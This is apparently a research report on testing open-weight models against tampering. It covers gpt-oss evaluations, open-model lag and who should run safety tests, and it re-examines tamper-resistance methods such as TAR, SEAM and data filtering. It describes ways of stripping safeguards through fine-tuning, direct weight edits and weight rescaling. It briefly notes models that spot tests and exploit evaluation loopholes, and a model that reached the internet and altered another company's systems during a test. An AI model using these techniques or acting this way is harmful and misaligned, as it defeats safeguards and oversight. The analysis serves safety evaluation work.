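For a release decision, the ceiling is the more useful result as long as it is low. If the strongest attack the developer can manage leaves the model well short of dangerous capability, it hardly matters how quickly an attacker can remove its refusals. If the ceiling is too high, the developer has to withhold the weights or use a resistance test to show that very few people could reach it. Wallace and colleagues write that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and that safe releases would then require new methods, including ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks.

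### Was the attack strong enough?

A low score after an attack can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the attack was weak. OpenAI's "worst case" is only the worst result that one company produced in the time it had.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have fallen short of the model's full capability. Their training examples were few and covered only some of the relevant skills. Their model used basic tools, although other researchers have had better results with systems that divide a task among several agents. They did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have helped more than practice did. The model card describes the cybersecurity results as probable lower bounds.

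The reply is that OpenAI tried more than one approach and had better methods than most attackers. In cybersecurity, three further techniques each added no more than four percentage points, too little for gpt-oss to match o3. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not help. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, its closed model of similar general ability, whose training data it had not stripped of biological material in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology, so reducing that material had apparently removed little that an attacker could restore for a quick gain.

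This is decent evidence about what an attacker could have done in August 2025, but weaker evidence about later attackers, who can apply newer training methods to the same weights. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

This matters more when the modified model's score is close to the experts' score. On ProtocolQA the model was almost 26 points below the experts, so the conclusion would change only if the attack had been very poor. On tacit knowledge it was only 4.3 points below them. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can say which gap mattered more.

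METR also points to a case it was not asked to consider, in which a biology company with more money than the imagined attacker retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result. Someone with no resources could then download a model more capable than the one OpenAI tested.

### When each release adds only a little

Comparing new models with existing ones has a weakness that better testing cannot fix. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the total increase in danger can grow without limit.

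The gpt-oss figures can illustrate this. On ProtocolQA, the modified model scored 4.4 points more than the best other open model, a difference that Wallace and colleagues call slight. If six later releases each added another 4.4 points, the score would be

28.2 + 6 × 4.4 = 54.6

which is just above the expert baseline of 54. None of the six developers would have made a large change.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging a new model only against earlier ones as a slippery slope. It considers this especially bad policy for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the comparison proves mistaken. The earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the practice to a frog failing to notice that the water is slowly heating. It recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total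 risk is tolerable, and only then consider what a new model adds.

Defenders of marginal risk can rightly answer that withholding a single model achieves little if a similar one is already available, and gives up the benefits of releasing it. But this reasoning fails as a general rule, because each developer can point to the previous developer's release. Wallace and colleagues accept this, and say that developers of open models should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, asking whether the model reached High and whether it was ahead of other open models. A fixed limit is the right reply to the defenders' objection, but outsiders cannot check that a limit stays fixed unless they know what it is. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Where new tests make changes necessary, it suggests regular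 updates that the developer shares before any evaluation that relies on them.

### Which models to compare with

A marginal-risk analysis also depends on what the analyst counts as already available. In its biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If o3's safeguards stop some of those attempts, people can get less from it than the comparison assumes, and an open model of equal ability adds more risk. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to examine how well a closed model's safeguards work rather than assume that they fail or succeed.

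The open-weight baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. The researchers first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the modified gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which strengthened the case for release within weeks even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

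Later models have overtaken those of 2025. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, AISI gives both the same tasks, finds the closed model that performs most like the open one, and counts the months between their release dates. One set of 70 short tasks ranges from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years of security experience. On these tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was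 four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives a lag of just under seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stop because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

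The estimate is a baseline, not a worst-case test, because AISI did not fine-tune the open models or otherwise try to get the most out of them. AISI says it probably underestimates them slightly, and warns against applying the result outside cybersecurity. Comparing scores also leaves out price. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone may be more dangerous with a slightly weaker model if it is cheap enough to let them make many more attempts.

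The estimate also went out of date quickly. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in early June a senior AISI official put the lag at five to seven months. By the time the July figure appeared, AISI was waiting to test another open model, Kimi K3. The Decoder later reported on a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which models tried to exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2, the leading open model in July, scoring 32.2% to its 24.4%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%.

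OpenAI could only compare gpt-oss with the models that existed in August 2025, so none of this makes its decision wrong. As stronger open models appear, gpt-oss also adds less to what attackers have. But a developer cannot reuse the comparison for a new release, because the open models of 2025 no longer represent what people can already download. The only part that still applies is the use of o3 as a fixed example of a model below High.

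Kimi K3 also shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. Based on the Chrome test scores, Kimi K3 would qualify for the lighter checks. But it was more capable than any other open model, and its release gave attackers something they could not previously download.

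## Who should run the tests: developers, outside evaluators or deployers

OpenAI chose the attacks for its gpt-oss study, ran them, set the thresholds and then decided to publish the weights. Outside reviewers improved the method but could not have stopped the release. The argument over who should run such tests is mostly about whether someone other than the developer should check the result, and how much testing should fall to the people who later modify the model or build it into a product.

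### Why the developer has to test first

A developer that gets a bad result before release can retrain the model, postpone publication or cancel it, but nobody who tests the model after release has those options.

Developers can also start earlier than anyone else. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the safety gap before training, while they can still choose the model's size, because the gap tends to widen as models grow. They also want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. An outsider might not know about such a change.

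MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a company should have to reduce its model's foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights, which he regards as a separate business decision. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. An outside testing company set up a cybersecurity test wrongly, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to hold that version to a lower standard. If anything, it needs more testing, since Meta will not be able to recall it.

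However, a developer that tests its own model chooses the attacks, the attack budget and which results to publish, and a bad result delays its own product. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and looked for them in 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found all four practices in one family and none in most. Some developers may have run tests they did not report, but outsiders cannot rely on those.

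### What outside evaluators need before release

An outside evaluator has no launch date of its own to meet. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outsiders bring methods the developer may lack and can catch both dangers it missed and dangers it exaggerated. Their involvement also makes it harder for a company to publish only its best runs. An evaluator who works for several developers builds skills that each would otherwise have to develop alone. Charnock and colleagues warn that such an evaluator may unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another, but a small developer without a safety team would probably gain more than it lost.

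Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks developers who sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Appropriate access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap.

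| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | Term in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as activations | Substantial | State of the art | Large increases in capability |
| AL3, white-box | See all internal values and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

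These levels suit closed models better than open ones. Only the third level allows fine-tuning, so an evaluator with "best practice" access could not run the most common kind of tampering evaluation. If the developer then published the weights, anyone would have more access than the evaluator had.

The developer can avoid part of this problem by modifying the model and letting outsiders query the modified version. Black-box access can include a version that doesn't refuse requests, and SecureBio tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had already modified. Evaluators can check the scores this way, but they have to trust that the developer's attack was strong.

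Evaluators also need to know how the developer made the model. If they know the developer filtered biology papers out of the training data, for example, they can test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training the model on those papers. Charnock and colleagues add that internal test results and details of the safeguards help evaluators find what the developer overlooked and check its claims.

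Some evaluators get access to a model only after its release, while others get more than 20 business days beforehand. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, correct mistakes and repeat runs. But a long evaluation takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release schedule.

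Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out details of the model's design from its output, or misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of what each evaluator does, and software that lets evaluators examine a model without copying it. Some of the more advanced software is still slow or awkward to use on large models.

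Secrecy is less of a concern for an open-weight release, because the developer plans to publish the model's design along with its weights. The training data may still be secret, and the weights need protection until the developer decides to release them. If they leaked during the evaluation, the developer could no longer withhold the model after a bad result.

More access would not by itself give outside evaluators a say in release decisions. METR's review of the gpt-oss tests, for example, did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights.

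### Testing the version people use

The strongest argument for testing by modifiers and deployers is that only they know the final model and what it will do. A developer can't test a hospital's fine-tuned version connected to the hospital's records, because neither the version nor the connection exists yet. Tse and colleagues point out that a model's risk can change considerably with its users, its oversight and the systems that depend on it, even if its abilities stay the same. Accidental tampering also means that test results for the original model may no longer hold for the modified one.

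Tse and colleagues want modifiers, hosting platforms and deployers to have their own safety procedures, because the developer's internal controls do not cover copies of the weights that others hold. They cite similar advice from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, and from China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The committee wants developers and open-source communities to tell users what risks and security responsibilities come with a downloaded model.

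A deployer's test protects the people who use its product, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards from another copy, and that person has no reason to run a safety test. Deployers are therefore well placed to look for accidental tampering in their own versions, but the developer must still decide whether to publish the weights. Many deployers would also struggle to run the tests.

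Outside evaluators cannot check every derivative model either. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of models with different designs, with new ones appearing all the time. They note that tampering tests are especially hard to run at this scale because each test requires training the model further, and they call for shared infrastructure that balances thoroughness against efficiency. Until it exists, most derivatives will get whatever testing their makers choose to do, which makes the tests of the original model more important.

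### A framework that starts from the variants

The framework of Tse and colleagues comes from two Chinese organisations. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI develops the open-weight GLM models. The framework is voluntary and covers only models close to the current frontier.

Under the framework, a developer that plans to publish weights has to consider the range of versions other people might make, not just the one it releases. The developer of a closed model can assess the system as it intends to run it, with filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to assess the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could produce.

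They therefore consider it necessary to test a model's worst-case capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning, meaning deliberate retraining for harm, before an open-weight release. They also want auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal values, the third level in the table above.

Tse and colleagues would also set lower limits on dangerous capability for open-weight models. A closed model with a given level of ability may be tolerable because its developer can restrict who uses it and how. Once the weights are public, anyone from an ordinary user to a professional team can use the same ability, and the developer cannot exclude any of them. The limit also depends on how well society could cope with the resulting harm, so Tse and colleagues leave the final decision to judgement rather than a formula.

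The results sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and ready for full release, only if the risk is acceptable for both the original and modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or delays access to the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety.

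Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how the yellow zone might work. Z.AI says it first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety tests. Tse and colleagues do not mention whether the partners modified the model or only prompted it, so the example is better evidence for staged release than for tampering tests.

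The framework is less definite about who should do the testing. Tse and colleagues call for a third-party audit when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and for standard evaluation procedures and shared safety guidance when it only equals them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's figures, open models still trail closed ones in cybersecurity, so the audit requirement may rarely apply. A developer could do the adversarial fine-tuning itself, report no problems and satisfy most of the framework. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harm.

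### The July letter and a reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, argues against prohibiting open-weight models. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, reports more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Hugging Face.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open weights let many more people find faults and develop safeguards. They ask policymakers to invest in shared resources, including evaluation frameworks, and to avoid premature restrictions.

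The letter does not propose testing models before release, mention tampering tests, or take a position on who should run them. Much of the testing that the signatories praise depends on public weights, so it can start only after the weights are released, which nobody can undo. Such testing can still warn deployers and help improve the next model. Public investment in evaluation frameworks could pay for common tampering tests, though the signatories do not ask for these specifically.

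Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter within days. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this and agreed with much of the letter. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

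Amodei wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the results should settle whether open models are more dangerous. The results can settle this only if the tests reflect how people use open weights. He lists cyberattacks, biology and the model's own misbehaviour as subjects for testing, but does not specify that evaluators should modify the model first. An open-weight model tested without modification could pass because of refusals that anyone can remove. A requirement to test modified models would be harder on developers of open models than on Anthropic, which can keep its safeguards in place after release.

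### What governments ask for

As Tse and colleagues summarise the EU's code of practice, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must run evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they release the model under an open licence. Someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

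This rule makes some modifiers responsible for what they make, but probably not the typical deployer. A bank that fine-tunes a model for its customer helpline would presumably make much less than a significant change, so it would have no duty as a provider to test the result, even if the fine-tuning had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses how much testing the EU can reasonably demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a regulator should prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective evaluations, so researchers need to document both how well their tests work and how much work they require from developers. Prompt tests are usually easier to run than tampering tests. But the two are not equally effective for open-weight models, because fine-tuning recovered so much knowledge from models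 that had withstood prompts. Proportionality is therefore a poor reason to run only prompt tests.

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to develop a voluntary evaluation process for the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order's section on this process does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

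Thirty days would be longer than many outside evaluators get. However, MacCarthy reports that the programme, about which the administration has disclosed little, apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the government does not review the models that, unlike closed ones, developers cannot fix after release.

Several states have passed or considered AI laws. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as based on disclosure. A disclosure rule can reveal that a developer ran no tampering tests, but it does not by itself give outside evaluators access to the weights or give anyone the power to block their release. Anthropic supported all three measures, but in June Amodei concluded that transparency alone was no longer enough to address the risks. He proposed compulsory third-party audits, modelled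 on American aviation safety rules, for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research.

### What a developer can foresee and control

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends leaving open-weight models out of the federal review. The developer of a closed model controls the model, its safeguards and when customers get access, so reviewers can examine a defined product. Other people can modify an open-weight model once it is public, and the piece concludes that federal reviewers should not have to examine every such model before release.

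Tse and colleagues start from the same fact and conclude that developers must test more. The Examiner's argument works well against a review that only prompts the released version, since the result would reveal little about later versions. It works less well against a tampering evaluation, in which the evaluator makes and tests some of those later versions.

This answers the objection better for some modifications than for others. Any developer can foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, because people have already published thousands of models without them, but can't foresee everything that a company with rare data and a large budget might train into the model years later. It therefore seems fair to hold developers responsible for testing cheap and common modifications, and to expect anyone who retrains a model extensively to test the result before publishing it. The EU's rule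 on significant changes divides responsibility in roughly this way.

MacCarthy rejects the criticism that safeguards on open models are pointless because anyone can remove them. He replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or training another model on their output, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right, but the comparison has limits, since the developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it for a customer or suspend the customer's account. A better reply to the criticism is that a worst-case capability test does not depend on the safeguards surviving.

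Developers also differ from hosting platforms and cloud companies in what they control after release. MacCarthy argues that a government could enforce a ban on a dangerous open-weight model through these companies, because most people would need one of them to download or run it. The argument is more convincing for the largest models, which need a lot of hardware, than for small ones that run on a laptop. Reaching services abroad would also take international cooperation, as MacCarthy accepts.

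### Cost and the power to stop a release

Requiring outside approval would give the tests force but also slow developers down. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, compares an AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He expects models to wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same rules, gets ahead.

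The length of the queue would depend on which models needed approval. Requiring it for every derivative model would overwhelm the system immediately, but the delay might be short if only the few most capable original models needed it. The industry proposals that Amodei supports would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Even so, a full audit costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and give other countries the lead in open models.

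A duty to run tampering tests reflects a real difference between the two kinds of release, so it is not necessarily a penalty of this kind. It could become one if only the largest companies had the means to run an acceptable test, or if regulators treated the removal of refusals as a failure in itself, because every open-weight model would then fail, however little dangerous knowledge it had.

Sacks's point about China is harder to answer, because a user anywhere can download a model that its developer never tested. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, but thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, gives his view a little support. It took part in the framework and endorsed adversarial fine-tuning before release, although nothing obliges it or its competitors to carry it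 out.

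## Do claims of tamper resistance hold up when others test them?

A resistance test result is of little use if another team gets a very different one. Several research groups have designed safeguards to survive modification and reported how much fine-tuning those safeguards withstood. When other groups attacked the same safeguards, they mostly found less resistance than the original groups had reported.

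### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, which scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text. Unlearning alone gives little protection. In the paper's tests, it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy back to an average of 61.6%.

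The next stage rehearses the attack. The developers fine-tune the model on hazardous material for up to 64 steps and measure how much knowledge comes back. They then return to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would recover less. They repeat this hundreds of times, and each adjustment tries to lower a sum of two penalties:

total penalty = λ₁ × (penalty for knowledge recovered in the simulated attack) + λ₂ × (penalty for damage to harmless abilities)

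λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. Without the second penalty, the developers could get excellent resistance by filling the model with noise.

The measure of recovery matters a lot. An older method trained models to make the attacker's error as large as possible, but the error spiked in the first few steps of an attack and then dropped. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked model to spread its next-word predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary. After enough training, the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

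TAR was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against 28 fine-tuning attacks, usually 1,000 steps long and sometimes 5,000. After the attacks, the model's average accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 31.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With each of the four rival methods, the average was at least 57%. TAR also lowered accuracy on a general exam from 67.3% to 54.9%.

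The abstract of the first version said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the current abstract says "hundreds" instead of "thousands".

### From thousands to hundreds

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined safeguards of this kind in several case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order in which an attack goes through its training examples, which an attacker can change without extra effort.

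Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to the software that shuffled the examples, which had used a default random seed instead of theirs. As a result, their test attacks only used orders that had already come up during TAR's training. After fixing this, they ran the same 1,000-step attack five times with the examples in different orders. Resistance held for 500 steps in every run and varied after that.

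They also found that the supposedly harmless text they had used to preserve general ability contained a lot of hazardous material, which had left the model open to prompt-based attacks. They cleaned the data and retrained the model, and report that the weakness no longer appears.

The average score changed little, from 31.3% over 28 attacks in the first version of the paper to 35.2% over 26 in an appendix to the revised version. The averages alone don't show why the claim in the abstract had to be scaled back. They are also a poor summary of resistance, because an attacker needs only one success.

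The first version of the paper reported that two of the 28 attacks used a more accessible kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and TAR did not withstand them. Tamirisa and colleagues thought future work could easily fix this, because they had already fixed a similar problem. When they added one type of attack to the training, accuracy after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. But developers can only train against attacks they know about. In tests by Che and colleagues, TAR again resisted tampering better than the other methods, but the copy they tested could hardly write fluent text.

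Re-tests of unlearning had similar results. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked unlearned models in various ways. Casper and colleagues cite their work, along with that of Qi and Che, as evidence that a safeguard can look robust against some kinds of tampering and fail against others. Even methods designed to resist tampering showed this pattern.

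According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps in outside tests. In those tests, most refusal training and unlearning fails within dozens of steps.

This contrast is less stark than it looks, because fine-tuning usually processes several examples in each step. With eight examples per step, an attack of 500 steps uses 4,000 examples, so a defender's "thousands" of examples and a tester's "several hundred" steps could describe the same run. However, both versions of TAR's abstract counted steps, so its claim did become weaker.

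### Attacks that need no training

Most of these tests relied on fine-tuning. Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing may not need fine-tuning, because the model usually has the harmful knowledge already. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two simpler attacks on TAR and on SEAM, a safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. One attack edits the weights directly to weaken refusal, and the other works through the text given to the model. Neither involves fine-tuning, so neither triggers the loss of ability that SEAM relies on.

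The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in each of three standard sets that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered before and after the direct edit.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM protected the model barely better than ordinary refusal training did on two of the three sets, while TAR did much better on all three. The attack through the model's input was far weaker and never added more than nine points on models of this size.

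These figures are higher than a single edited model would usually reach, because Kuo and colleagues tried nearly a hundred variations of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. When they picked one variation in advance, SEAM still answered 84% of the AdvBench requests but only 8% of those in HarmBench. Picking ten in advance gave 85% of the full effect on average, so an attacker would not need to search for long.

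The TAR results are the least reliable. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues had used 64 steps and found that training against longer attacks made the resistance last longer. Kuo and colleagues' version also answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, four times as many as the model with ordinary refusal training. Their breakdown of the same search by number of attempts also gives TAR's final HarmBench figure as 77%, not 33%. The experiment shows that the edit works against their version of TAR, but not how well it would work against the original.

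*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found a similar weakness in three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One had a self-destructive safeguard, and another, SafeLM, was trained for safety from the start rather than at the end. Manipulating prompts or internal activations substantially increased the rate of harmful responses. The study recommends testing models at the prompt, activation and weight levels before release.

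A count of fine-tuning steps is therefore a poor measure of resistance to attackers who skip fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues included the direct edit in the safeguard's training, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same remedy, and it has the same limit.

### Models that never learned the material

Removing a model's refusals is of little use if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge they were meant to keep from users. Deep Ignorance, by O'Brien and colleagues, aimed for this by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

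O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than the several hundred steps that outsiders have confirmed for other methods. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost only about $200. The models were small, and a step costs more on a larger one. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how many more steps a larger model would withstand, so nobody can simply extrapolate the result to a frontier model.

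A model can also get the missing knowledge without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still draw on a text supplied with the question. Many models can now fetch such texts from the web.

It is unclear how much a filtered model helps an attacker who supplies it with text or a search tool. Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool might be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but they know of no test of this on large models. Some unlearning methods stopped the model from using supplied text, but only until someone tampered with the model. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant way to prevent a model from using such text.

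### Why missing information does not guarantee resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even if a developer could show that a model contained no information about a dangerous subject, this wouldn't guarantee that an attacker would need a long time to teach the model that subject.

Information here means mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero when the two are statistically independent. For filtering, the two things are a set of harmful documents and the model's weights, and the value is zero if the developer removes all of these documents before training. For unlearning, the two things are the right answers and the model's internal representation of the questions, and the value is zero if nobody could use the representation to do better than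 guessing.

A certificate would turn this value into a minimum number of fine-tuning steps any attacker would need. Rosati and colleagues show that when the information is zero, this guaranteed minimum cannot be more than one step.

Their proof uses a model with a single weight, *a*. The input *x* is either −1 or +1, the right answer is *x* itself, and the model outputs *a* × *x*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0. The output is then always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. No harmful data has affected the weight either, so both measures of information are zero. The model's error is

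½(*a* − 1)²

Fine-tuning moves a weight against the slope of the error. The slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 raises *a* to 1, and the model now gets every answer right.

A model that contains zero information can also resist this attack completely. Suppose the model has two weights and outputs *a* × *b* × *x*. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step of fine-tuning again makes it perfect. If both weights are 0, the slope is zero for each, so ordinary fine-tuning never changes either one. Both releases output 0 for every input and contain the same information.

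An attacker can speed up fine-tuning by rescaling a model's weights, without first changing what the model does. Suppose a model outputs *abx*, where *a* and *b* are weights and *x* is the input. The output is *x* when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and also when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. But adding 0.1 to *b* changes the output to 1.1*x* in the first version and 2*x* in the second. An attacker can rescale pairs of weights in a large language model in a similar way, in a single quick pass and with no extra data. A guarantee based only on information would therefore have to hold for the version that fine-tunes fastest among those an attacker could reach.

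The theorem has limits, most of which Rosati and colleagues state clearly. It concerns recovery by fine-tuning and counts only the steps after any rescaling. It rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model and uses only mutual information, but it does not show that real filtered models recover in one step. A model with zero information about one set of harmful documents may also still know the subject, because it can learn much of the same science from harmless text. Filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down, and a guarantee might be possible with further assumptions about how the weights change during an attack. Two earlier papers led by Rosati study guarantees about the speed of fine-tuning under specified assumptions about the attack.

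### A second look at Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues also tested their idea on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from Deep Ignorance, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They rescaled the filtered model to make it learn faster and the unfiltered one to make it learn slower. Then they fine-tuned each version for just under 300 steps on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and repeated this three times. The table gives the average final accuracy as a percentage.

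| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 |

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original results "simply artifacts" of the way the weights represent the model, but their figures support a weaker claim. Rescaling completely closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the questions used in fine-tuning, but a model can memorise those answers. On new questions, which better indicate recovered knowledge, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 new questions, 6 points is about six questions, too few to tell whether a real difference remains.

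The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues used rescaling to speed up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, although an attacker could speed up either. If the unfiltered model had also gained from rescaling, more of the gap might have remained. Fewer than 300 steps on quiz questions can't show whether the filtered models withstand 10,000 steps on other material. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

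The slowed-down model is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on resistance tests, because it had learned from all the hazardous documents yet scored slightly lower on new questions than the filtered model did as released. A developer could improve its test results by rescaling the weights, without removing any knowledge, and an attacker could undo the change in moments. In a smaller experiment, on a tiny language model that had unlearned two categories of news, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover them from 280 to 25. This was a single run, but it suggests that step counts can depend heavily on the scale of the weights, which few evaluators would think to check.

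### Claims a test can support

The true resistance of a safeguard is the effort required by the best possible attack. A test only finds the effort required by the best attack the evaluators tried:

resistance measured in a test ≥ true resistance

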